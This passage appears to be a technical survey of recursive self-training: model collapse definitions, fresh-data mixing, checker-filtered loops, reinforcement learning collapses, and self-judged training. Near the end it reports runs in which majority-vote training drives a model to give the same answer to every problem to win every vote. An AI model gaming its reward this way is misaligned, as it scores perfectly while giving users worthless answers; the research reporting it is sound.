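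The same loop can count as model collapse under one definition but not another. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, count eight meanings of the term in the research literature, some of which conflict. They argue that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic conditions, such as throwing away all earlier data. Schaeffer was also a lead author on the accumulation paper. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, use another definition, which compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data.

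The accumulating linear loop is a useful test case for these definitions.

| Definition of collapse | Does the accumulating linear loop collapse? |
|---|---|
| Error grows without limit (Gerstgrasser and colleagues) | No, it stays below 1.64 times the first error |
| Distance from the original keeps growing (Alemohammad and colleagues) | Yes, but by less each time |
| More data no longer help (Dohmatob and colleagues) | Yes, the error rises slightly as data are added |
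| Error is much larger than with the same amount of natural data (Wu, Zhou and Su) | Yes, more than 160 times larger after 100 generations |

The last figure is so large because the loop's error rose by 63%, while 100 batches of natural data would have reduced the first generation's error to less than a hundredth of its original value. Accumulation therefore protects what the first model learned, but in this setting it doesn't improve on it. This is a much weaker result than that of game programs, whose later generations were far better than the first.

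Definitions also explain part of the disagreement about fixed real data. Alemohammad and colleagues found that keeping the original photographs only delayed the decline, but they counted any continuing drift as failure. In nearly all their loops, unlike in full accumulation, the synthetic data had a fixed size and came only from the latest model. In the linear model, the error still levels off under that arrangement, at 1.33 times the first generation's if half of every dataset is the original data and half comes from the latest model. The image experiments were less favourable, probably because image networks also add errors of the other two kinds.

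### How much fresh data a loop needs

In the bell-curve loop, very little fresh data is enough to prevent complete collapse. If each generation of 100 samples includes one new value from the original distribution, the expected variance settles at about 66% of the original instead of falling to zero. With ten new values, it settles at about 95%. When the curve has become too narrow, a fresh value has a strong effect because it usually lies far outside the curve. In Physical Review Letters, Yasser Roudi and colleagues report that a tiny amount of data from a fixed outside source can also prevent collapse in exponential families, a large class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve.

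Even if a few fresh examples keep a diffusion model's variance above zero, the model may still be far less accurate than its developers want. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) retrained a diffusion model for 20 generations on artificial data with several clusters. When 10% of each generation's data was fresh, the clusters gradually dispersed. At 50% they spread out noticeably but kept their structure, and at 90% they remained stable.

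Their theory explains how the fresh share, α, limits the build-up of error. If the error that each generation adds, ε², is small, the total after N generations is roughly proportional to

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}(1-\alpha)^{2(N-1-k)}\,\varepsilon_k^2$$

apart from a bias term. An error from m generations earlier thus has only (1 − α)^(2m) of its original weight. With half the data fresh, an error from three generations back counts for less than 2%. With a tenth fresh, it still counts for 53%. If every generation adds the same error, the sum levels off at about 5.3 times that error for α = 0.1, 1.3 times for α = 0.5 and 1.01 times for α = 0.9.

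This also qualifies the claim in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) that collapse is generally considered irreversible and recovery nearly impossible. A closed loop can't recover information that is gone from both its data and its weights, but if fresh data keep arriving, the effect of old errors fades and lost cases can return.

Better training can't remove every error. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) examines a model that learns perfectly but, like real diffusion models, stops removing noise slightly early because the last part of the process is numerically unstable. Every picture it generates keeps a little noise. The next model learns this noise as part of the data and adds its own.

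The loop converges to a blend of increasingly blurred versions of the original data, in which data that have passed through the model k + 1 times make up a share α(1 − α)^k. Fine detail disappears first, while broad features such as the average last longer. For example, if the data have two peaks, at −2 and 2, each with variance 1, and the sampler leaves noise with a variance of about 0.095 in each round, the peaks are still distinct after 13 rounds and merge in the 14th. If a tenth of the data is fresh (α = 0.1), about a quarter of the final blend has been through at least 14 rounds and has lost the two peaks. Khelifa and colleagues show that, in the idealised case, a developer can eliminate this compounding by stopping the sampler closer to the end in each successive generation.

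Rare cases may need more protection than these averages suggest. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained image models for six rounds on small pictures of clothes and accessories. They mixed fresh examples with the previous model's output and added random disturbances to some of the synthetic data. By the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Pictures of other items had changed enough to be labelled as bags and had replaced them, so a count of pictures per category would not have shown most of the loss.

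Fresh data also may not prevent collapse if the rest of the training set comes from a bad enough source. Wu, Zhou and Su analysed groups of models that learn from each other. A source is stable if it doesn't change, like a collection of natural data or a model that is no longer being trained. Suppose one model learns only from its own output, and a second learns both from that model and from a stable source. The first collapses because no information from a stable source reaches it. The second collapses too, because it keeps training on the first model's output, which has growing errors. If the first model also learned from the stable source, even indirectly, both could stay accurate for any number of rounds.

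In theory, fully closed loops have the worst prospects. Hector Zenil argued in a January 2026 preprint that self-training must degenerate as the share of outside data falls to zero, because finite samples reduce diversity and nothing corrects the model's drift away from the truth. The bell curve degenerates in essentially this way. The argument assumes that each model learns by imitating samples of earlier output and that outside information fades away. The first assumption doesn't hold for a program that can test its answers. The second, read most broadly, is also too strong, because the accumulating linear loop has a real share of just 1/n and yet its error stays bounded. The original data become a tiny part of the total, but the later data still carry much of the original information.

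### What changes when a loop selects its data

The main assumption behind these results is that each model imitates whatever the last one produced, which is not true when the output is selected. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, but it corrected its mistakes using the results of games against itself. Fresh human data is therefore only one way to supply an outside signal. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) analyses another, in which people or a program with expert knowledge correct the synthetic data before the next model trains on it.

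Selecting without outside information is riskier. Keeping only the answers to which a model assigns the highest probability is roughly equivalent to lowering λ in Alemohammad and colleagues' experiments. The remaining answers may look better, but their variety will shrink faster than it would without selection. The model's own ratings can avoid this only if they add information that the answers' probabilities don't already contain.

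Even a perfect checker doesn't solve the sampling problem, because it can reject wrong answers but can't restore right answers that the model no longer produces. Suppose a model uses an unusual method in one out of ten correct solutions to a problem, and the loop keeps ten correct solutions. There is a 35% chance that none of them uses that method. Accuracy may rise in every round while such methods disappear, and a score based on one answer per problem won't show the loss. A method can survive if it is useful on many other problems, so rarely useful methods are most at risk.

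Restarting training each generation only partly protects against collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues began every generation with new random weights, and their models still got worse when the data were replaced, because each model could learn only from the previous model's samples. Restarting from a pretrained language model protects more, since the original weights restore some of what the model learned from human text. Fine-tuning on narrow enough data can still erode that knowledge. Keeping verified answers from earlier rounds, as Schröder did with the growing pool of Lua programs, adds some of the protection of accumulating data, though the training set grows each round.

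## Retraining on answers that an outside checker has passed

Suppose a language model solves a mathematics problem one time in four. Retraining it on eight of its own solutions would, on average, leave that rate unchanged, because about six of them would be wrong, the same proportion as before. If a checker first discards the wrong ones, training on the remaining two or so makes a right answer more likely.

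In each round, these loops typically generate 4 to 32 solutions to each problem, check them against an answer key or program tests, and fine-tune the original model on those that pass.

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the current model gives solution y to problem x. Let r(x,y) be 1 if the checker accepts the solution and 0 if it doesn't, and let a(x) be the share of the model's solutions to x that the checker accepts. The accepted solutions then follow the distribution

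$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)}{a(x)}$$

If the model solves a problem 25% of the time (a(x) = 25%), each right solution is four times as common in the filtered data as in the model's own output. Acceptance by the checker then provides two bits of information, as much as narrowing four equally likely possibilities down to one. It provides only 0.15 bits for a problem the model solves 90% of the time, but 4.3 bits for one it solves 5% of the time. Without a checker, the training distribution q equals the model's output distribution p, so the data contain nothing new to learn apart from sampling noise.

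A model that reproduced q exactly would solve all these problems after one round. Real training captures only part of q, and some problems have no accepted solutions at first. As the model improves, it solves a few of those, which adds them to the training data. This is the main argument for repeating the process.

Singh and colleagues derive their loop, ReST-EM, from expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between filling in missing data and refitting a model. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, the average success rate on the training problems can't fall from one round to the next. When scores fall, the cause must be limited samples, imperfect training, or a test that differs from the training problems.

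### From STaR to rStar-Math

In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, a loop that used only one solution per problem. Failed attempts contributed nothing to training, so the model soon stopped solving new problems. To fix this, they showed the model the right answer as a hint, asked it for reasoning that led to that answer, and trained it on the reasoning with the hint removed.

In one experiment, the model learned to add numbers of up to five digits by writing out each carry. At first it got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds its overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 examples without written reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a model trained with STaR reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop until scores levelled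 off and reported the best result.

Their checker looked only at the final answer, so on a question with five choices, even worthless reasoning will pass about one time in five. Hints make this worse. When Singh and colleagues tried them, many more solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, so ReST-EM leaves out hints and relies on many random samples per problem. Its gains still diminished after a couple of rounds, and Singh and colleagues thought this might be due to overfitting to a small set of training problems.

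*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) returns to the tree search used in expert iteration. The model writes each step of a solution together with a piece of Python code, and the search drops steps whose code fails to run. A second model, trained on the search results, scores the steps and guides later searches. The loop ran for four rounds on 747,000 problems with known answers.

| Round | Training problems solved | Score on the MATH benchmark, without search |
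|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 58.8% |
| 1 | 60.2% | 69.6% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 73.6% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| 4 | 90.3% | 78.4% |

The loop ended because it had nearly run out of usable problems, although scores were still rising by two or three points a round. Guan and colleagues examined 20 of the unsolved problems and found that the answer key was wrong for 19 of them.

Factors other than repetition also contributed to this progress. A much larger model, with 236 billion parameters, wrote the solutions for the first round, and the researchers searched far longer on hard problems in the fourth. The paper's best-known result, a rise from 58.8% to 90.0% on MATH, also includes the effect of search at test time.

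### The drift towards easy problems

A checker accepts more solutions to easy problems, so those problems dominate the training data. Suppose the model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 5% of the time. Four samples of each yield 3.6 and 0.2 accepted solutions on average, so 95% of the new data come from the easy problem. The hard problem has an 81% chance of contributing nothing.

Drawing 16 samples instead of four lowers that chance to 44%, but the easy problem still supplies 95% of the data. The formula for q divides by a(x), which gives every problem the same weight. Most loops skip the division and train on every accepted solution, so a problem's weight is proportional to how often the model solves it.

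Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, measured the drift toward easy problems in models that answer mathematics questions about pictures. The "Matthew effect" is a sociological term for the rich getting richer. The original problems were spread fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty. In the data that Qwen2-VL-7B generated from them, the easiest level made up 51.1% and the hardest about 1.5%. Over five rounds, problems that the model always solved took up a growing share, displacing those it solved one time in four.

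The solutions also got shorter, especially for the hardest problems, where length mattered most. Those solutions began as the longest and shrank by 56.5%. By the fifth round they averaged 136 tokens and were the shortest of all. The checker can't distinguish a short, lucky guess from a careful derivation if both end in the right answer.

Scores mostly levelled off rather than collapsing. With 16 samples per problem, Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 23.7% to a peak of 43.7% on problems like those it trained on, and ended at 43.0%. After one round, the model trained with 16 samples per problem was 3.9 points ahead of one trained with four, but after five rounds it was 0.4 points behind. A second model, InternVL2.5-4B, lost more on unfamiliar problems. With eight samples per problem, its score on the MathVerse test rose from 29.3% to 33.1%, then fell to 30.0%.

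Guo and colleagues tried four ways to restore the balance. The table shows how each one affected Qwen2-VL-7B after five rounds with 16 samples per problem.

| Change to the training data | Score on familiar types of problem |
|---|---|
| None | 43.0% |
| Keep at most four solutions per problem | 45.9% |
| Repeat solutions until every solved problem appears equally often | 47.1% |
| Draw extra samples for problems with many failures | 43.4% |
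| Start new attempts partway through a correct solution | 47.7% |

Repeating solutions has the same effect as dividing by a(x) would. It cut the easiest level's share of the data to 24.8% and raised the hardest level's to 6.6%, but it can't help with a problem that has no accepted solution. The remedies were less reliable for InternVL2.5-4B. When Guo and colleagues limited that model to four solutions per problem, again with 16 samples, its average score on three tests fell from 49.6% to 47.9%.

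### Loops that peak within five rounds

In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran newer versions of STaR and ReST-EM on models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models first learned from 1,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and those solutions stayed in the training data throughout. Every round restarted from the original weights. The table gives the three models' average accuracy on two tests, one of school mathematics and one of medical licensing questions.

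| Method | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, one solution per problem | 62.5% | 64.3% | 65.1% | 64.8% |
| ReST-EM, ten solutions per problem | 62.5% | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| HSIR, the authors' method | 62.5% | 69.2% | 70.7% | 71.3% |

Some scores fell early, which the averages don't show. On the medical questions, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with STaR fell from 50.8% in the second round to 47.8% in the third, slightly below its score before the loop began. Zhong and colleagues continued to five rounds only with the smallest model on the medical questions. In that run, scores with STaR and ReST-EM rose and then fell, while scores with HSIR kept rising by smaller and smaller amounts. Zhong and colleagues suggest that overfitting to easy examples caused the declines, but they didn't test this directly. Their explanation fits the drift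 that Guo and colleagues measured.

HSIR gets more data from hard problems by reusing failed attempts. Of the medical questions the model got wrong in all ten tries, nearly 70% had at least one attempt that mentioned the right answer and then moved on to a wrong one. HSIR cuts the reasoning off at that point and asks for a final answer. It also removes accepted solutions that repeat themselves. Reusing failed attempts this way is less convincing on a test with four options, because a solution that wavers between them will often mention the right one by chance.

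Continued training can do more harm on other tasks than on the one being trained. Zhong and colleagues also tried a method that trains on pairs of right and wrong solutions and continues from the previous round's weights. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on school mathematics kept its gains in mathematics, but its score on the medical questions fell from 52.6% after the first round to 48.4% and then 41.3%. With HSIR's choice of training data, the medical score stayed near 53.5%, so continuing from the previous round's weights was not enough on its own to cause the loss.

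These two sets of experiments also provide better evidence that several rounds beat one large one, which was uncertain from the Lua programs and the original ReST-EM. Zhong and colleagues compared three rounds of ReST-EM with a single round that drew three times as many solutions per problem. The single round averaged 67.4% and the three rounds 69.7%. Guo and colleagues pooled the solutions from five rounds of eight samples each and trained one model on them. It scored 65.0% on familiar types of problem, while a model trained on 40 samples drawn all at once scored 59.1%. The advantage was smaller over all three tests, 49.7% against 48.1%. Later models evidently produce useful solutions that the first model rarely produces.

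### Reinforcement learning that climbs and collapses

Reinforcement learning usually keeps updating the same weights instead of restarting each round, so damage from bad updates can accumulate.

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive-programming tasks. A checker ran each program and gave a reward of 1 or 0. Lin used REINFORCE, which makes each sampled answer more likely in proportion to its reward. In one run of 200 updates, the 7B model's score rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 updates and then fell almost to zero.

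The main experiments ran ten campaigns of 20 updates in sequence, with each campaign starting from weights that the previous one produced. For the 7B model, the average campaign peaked at 34% and ended at 17%. Part of that gap would appear even without a collapse, because the highest of 20 noisy readings will usually exceed the last one. Still, about a quarter of the campaigns ended below 30% of their peak.

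Lin first tried a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, a standard safeguard in reinforcement learning. In three successive 50-update campaigns, the model without a penalty ended at 6%, 75% and 22%. With a fixed penalty it ended at 7%, 10% and 8%, and with a gradually rising penalty at 0%, 6% and 0%. Lin attributes this to the penalty tying the model to the damaged version from the previous campaign. That can't explain the first campaign's results, because no damaged version came before it.

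The other remedies acted at different points in the chain:

- CARE, Lin's own method, looks at each campaign after it ends and decides whether to reuse, shorten or reject its settings.
- Early stopping carries forward the weights from a campaign's best update and ends the next campaign three updates after the point where the last one peaked.
- GRPO, a widely used variant of reinforcement learning, compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem.

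For a group of answers with rewards R, GRPO gives answer g the weight

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

If four of 16 programs pass, each pass gets a weight of about 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so training makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the problem has no effect on the update.

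| Method | 3B model, score after ten campaigns | 7B model, score after ten campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| REINFORCE with CARE | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO alone | 6.8% | 20.7% |
| GRPO with CARE | 4.7% | 20.4% |
| GRPO with early stopping | not tested | 17.0% |

CARE helped the small model but made no clear difference to the larger one. GRPO helped the larger model, although its scores fell about as far within each campaign as under REINFORCE. Two of the three runs that combined GRPO with early stopping beat GRPO alone, and the third fell to zero in its last campaign.

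The untrained 7B model scored about 25%, so no method clearly left it better off after ten campaigns. But Lin's results varied too much between tests to establish how much programming ability the model lost. On one set of Python problems, five campaigns of plain REINFORCE lowered the 7B model's score to 12.3%. On another set, models trained that way scored 41.5%, higher than an untrained model with 32 billion parameters.

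The value of choosing good weights to continue from is uncertain too. A new campaign that started from update 50 of the long run ended at 81%, and one that started from update 150 ended at zero. But over the whole campaign they averaged 27% and 24%, so much of the difference at the end may have been luck.

Lin used only 50 training problems per campaign, which makes overfitting likely. The results show that an accurate checker isn't enough to make repeated training safe, but they don't show that collapse within 50 updates is normal.

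### How right answers lose their variety

A limited sample can miss a rare method, as in raw retraining, and a method that no longer appears can't earn a reward. Reinforcement learning also favours common right answers over rare ones, even with unlimited samples.

Imagine that a model has three possible answers to a problem. It gives a right answer by a common method 40% of the time, a right answer by a rarer method 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 50% of the time. The model assigns each answer i a score z_i, and its probability p_i is proportional to exp(z_i). A small update that raises the average reward as steeply as possible changes the scores by

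$$\Delta z_i = \eta\, p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where η is the step size, r_i is the answer's reward and r̄ is the average reward. Both right answers gain, but the common one gains four times as much because it comes up four times as often. That widens its lead, so it gains an even larger share of the next update.

If these updates continue until the model is right 99% of the time, the common method has a probability of about 96% and the rarer one about 3%. The rarer method is then less likely than it was at the start, even though the checker accepted it every time. Fine-tuning that fitted the accepted solutions perfectly would have kept the original ratio, giving 80% and 20%.

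Researchers often track this loss through entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's answers are. In the example, entropy falls from about 1.4 bits to 0.3. A real network uses the same weights for many problems, so its numbers will differ, but a reward for correctness alone is still the same for a new right answer as for another copy of an old one.

A model whose answers lose variety can eventually stop learning. When it gives 16 identical wrong answers to a hard problem, GRPO has no differences in score to learn from, so the problem adds nothing to training. Random sampling is also less likely to find a better method, much as a game program without dice or added noise may keep returning to the same positions.

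Lin suspects that narrowing caused the collapses, but the main runs tracked only test scores. Narrowing onto right answers wouldn't lower a score by itself, so something must also have made the remaining answers wrong. Lin cites *Prosperity Before Collapse* (2026), which traces a similar rise and fall to a loss of entropy in models that train on outdated samples.

One proposed remedy changes what earns the reward. According to Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding single answers pushes a model towards cautious, similar responses, and this has led to rewards based on pass@k. A group of k answers then succeeds if any one of them is right. For a problem with success rate a, the benefit of a small improvement is proportional to

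$$k\,(1-a)^{k-1}$$

With k = 4, this is 0.004 for a problem the model solves 90% of the time and 3.4 for one it solves 5% of the time. There is therefore far more to gain from training on the hard problem, which also counters the drift towards easy problems.

### Does training with a checker add abilities?

Pass@1 can rise without the model becoming able to solve any new problems, and even while it loses the ability to solve some. Suppose that before training, a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average pass@1 has risen from 16% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

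*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real models. The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. They concluded that this kind of training mostly concentrates abilities the original model already has, whereas distillation from a stronger teacher could add new ones.

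If that is right, a loop with a checker cannot improve beyond what its first model can occasionally do. But Singh and colleagues had reported that ReST-EM improved pass@k as well as pass@1, so the pattern may depend on the training method and on how large k is.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of problem. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 updates on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and programming. They penalised the model for moving away from a reference version, which they periodically replaced with a recent copy of the model. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the original was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the original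 was already strong, pass@k at large k improved little or fell.

ProRL's run also lasted about ten times as long as Lin's chains without the same collapse, even though it included a kind of penalty that failed in Lin's experiment. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason, but an obvious candidate is that ProRL used a far larger and more varied set of problems.

Another objection is that a model can pass the test by lucky guessing. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common benchmark, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its answer was right and another model judged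 its reasoning correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME even with many tries. The result depends on how well the judging model can spot bad reasoning, but it suggests that lucky guesses inflated some of the original models' scores. Guessing explains much less in programming, where a random program almost never passes a full set of tests.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so a finite number of failures can't prove that it was unable to solve a problem. If it succeeds on average once in 10,000 tries, 128 attempts will all fail about 99% of the time. A loop that draws 32 solutions per problem would have only a 0.3% chance of finding a correct one in any one round. It could still find one if training on easier problems made success more likely, and ProRL's results suggest that this sometimes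 happens.

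## Retraining on answers that the model itself has judged

Many questions people ask language models have no answer key, and no program can test whether advice is sound or a letter reads well. Continued training on such questions has to rely on the model's own judgements. The model can score its answers or treat its most common answer as correct. A related method avoids judging by training the model to prefer a dataset's answers to its own.

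### Scoring its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had Meta's Llama 2 70B both write answers and grade them. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new question and scored each answer out of five three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a training pair, unless they tied. The first of these rounds produced 3,964 pairs and the second produced 6,942.

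The model learned from the pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO). For a question x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here p is the model in training, and p_ref is a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model that started the round. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, 0.1 in this experiment. Both fractions equal 1 at first. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was and the rejected one less likely. Only the order of the two scores matters, so a pair graded 5 and 4 counts as much as a pair graded 5 and 0.

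Each round started from the previous round's weights. Yuan and colleagues measured progress with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won. It also includes a rerun from *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which applied the method to a newer, smaller model with a control on answer length.

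| Loop | Before any self-judged round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, Llama 2 70B | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% | not run | not run |
| Self-rewarding, Llama-3-8B | 22.9% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-rewarding, Llama-3-8B | 22.9% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Yuan and colleagues describe their run as three iterations, but the first was the fine-tuning on human data. They chose to stop after the third, and they expect that the effect "likely saturates" in practice. In the rerun, the gains held steady for three rounds and then almost vanished. Meta-rewarding, which also has the model judge its own judgements and train on the better ones, still gained four points in its fourth round.

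Part of the original gain may come from longer answers, which graders tend to rate higher. Preference training can amplify length, among other traits, and the model's answers more than doubled in length over the two self-judged rounds. In the rerun, answers grew by only about 5%, so length explains much less of the improvement there.

The model also became a slightly better judge, which should give the next round better training data. When two answers had a human ranking, the model agreed with it 78.7% of the time before the self-judged rounds, then 80.4% and 81.7%. Training on human grading examples had earlier produced a much larger gain, from 65.1% to 78.7%. Not every skill improved. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 59.3% and then 57.7%.

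The loop also relied on outside help. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote the new questions, and Anthropic's Claude 2 compared saved versions of the model being trained to pick the best point in each run. The judge's agreement with people also depended heavily on the researchers' grading instructions. An early version of the judge agreed with people 65.1% of the time with those instructions, but only 26.6% of the time with a differently worded set.

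In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), performance fell sooner. When a Llama-3-8B model judged its own answers, its win rate rose from 20.3% in the first round to 21.8% in the second, then fell to 16.9% in the third. The paper's own method also did worse in the third round. The paper reused the same questions in every round and suggests that new ones might have reduced the drop. The Meta-Rewarding experiments drew a new sample of 5,000 questions for each round, which fits that explanation but doesn't test it.

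### Preferring a dataset's answers to its own

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, replaced the judge with the rule that the dataset's answer is always better. Their method, SPIN, takes questions from a fine-tuning dataset and has the current model answer them. It then trains the next model with what amounts to the DPO loss, using the dataset's answer as preferred and the current model's as rejected. They call this self-play because the new model learns to tell its predecessor's answers from the dataset's.

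If each round finds the exact minimum of the loss, the next model is

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where λ plays the role of β. An answer gains probability if it is more common in the dataset than in the model's output, and loses probability if it is less common. Suppose the dataset gives one of two possible answers 80% of the time, while the model gives it 50% of the time. With λ = 2, the model's share goes to 67%, 74%, 77% and so on towards 80%.

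At 80%, the fraction equals 1 and nothing changes. The preferred and rejected answers then come from the same distribution, so each answer is preferred as often as it is rejected, and the pushes toward and away from it cancel out. This is SPIN's fixed point. The loop isn't closed, because the dataset determines which answer is preferred in every comparison, and without it the model would have no direction to move in. The dataset also limits how far the model can improve, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, since a model that matches it has nothing left to learn from it.

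The paper describes the dataset as human, but OpenAI's models generated its dialogues. The experiment is therefore closer to distillation from a stronger teacher than to learning from people.

The starting model was a version of Mistral-7B that had already trained on the dataset SPIN used. Its average score on six standard tests was 58.14. Four rounds of SPIN raised it to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16. Giving the starting model another pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset instead lowered its score to 57.23, so the gains depended on pairing the dataset's answers with the model's own. Starting a new round also helped, because extra training within the first round never reached the second round's score.

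The gains shrink from 2.66 points to 0.19, as one would expect near a fixed point. However, Chen and colleagues cut the step size to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised λ from 0.1 to 5 for the last one, and both changes hold the model closer to where it was. The levelling off is partly their doing. (With λ = 0.1, an exact solution would overshoot the target wildly, so the early rounds presumably worked because training stopped well short of the exact solution.)

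### Treating the most common answer as correct

A model without an answer key can still compare its answers with each other. In majority-vote training, it answers each problem n times, and the most frequent answer becomes the label:

$$r(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ ends in the most frequent answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Reinforcement learning then uses this reward instead of a checker's result. R-Zero uses the same kind of vote to label problems that a model has generated.

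Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability p. With nine samples, the right answer wins the vote with probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}p^k(1-p)^{9-k}$$

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives one of them with probability p. That answer wins a majority vote of nine samples 73% of the time if p is 60%, and 27% of the time if p is 40%. With 33 samples, the figures are about 88% and 12%, so more samples make the vote more decisive without adding information about which answer is correct. Training on the vote therefore makes the more likely answer even more likely, and it then wins later votes more often.

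If a model is right 60% of the time on seven problems out of ten and 40% of the time on the other three, its average accuracy is 54%. If the problems didn't affect each other, training would raise accuracy to 100% on the seven and lower it to zero on the three, so the average would rise to 70% and stay there. The ceiling is the share of problems on which the first model's most common answer is right.

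The model's most common answer is more likely to be right when there are many possible answers, as in most mathematics. A right answer that comes up only 30% of the time will nearly always be the most common if no wrong answer comes up more than 5% of the time. But a wrong answer can still be more common if many attempts make the same mistake. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model's likeliest answer drives that answer's probability to 1, whether or not it is true.

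Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran this loop on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each update used 16 problems with 32 answers to each, and new votes. They trained the model separately on three sets of problems and tested it on three other sets of competition problems. With each training set, the model's peak score was about twice its score before training. With two of the training sets, it matched the peak of a model trained with the correct answers.

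On the third and hardest problem set, DAPO, which contains 17,398 competition problems, the test score peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell. The peak was about three-quarters of the score that training on correct answers eventually reached. By update 1,200 the model answered "1" to every problem, along with some meaningless text. The model's agreement with itself rose sharply just as the test score fell. Giving the same answer to every problem wins every vote, so the model scored perfectly on the measure the loop was maximising.

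The run looks long when measured in updates but short when measured in data. It peaked after 200,000 to 300,000 sampled answers, about as many as Singh and colleagues drew for one round of ReST-EM. After 1,200 updates, it had gone through the problems only slightly more than once.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar end for Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions. At update 846, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on an unrelated problem about a spinning wheel. All its attempts gave the same answer, so they earned full reward.

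Easier problems delay the collapse but don't rule it out. Shafayat and colleagues' model was stable for two passes over the MATH benchmark's training problems, then deteriorated. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines on MATH for all three models tested, although a variant that also used reworded questions stayed stable.

Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Stopping early worked, because the peak came at nearly the same update on every test. It requires a small set of problems with known answers, which is an outside signal.
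- Training on only the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse for three full passes. The model's own agreement was enough to pick out the easy problems.
- Taking all the votes from the original model, before training began, kept training stable and gave about the same score.

The last result matters most for counting generations. If votes from the first model work as well as votes from each improved model, the later generations produced no better labels, and the loop used one generation's worth of information over many small steps.

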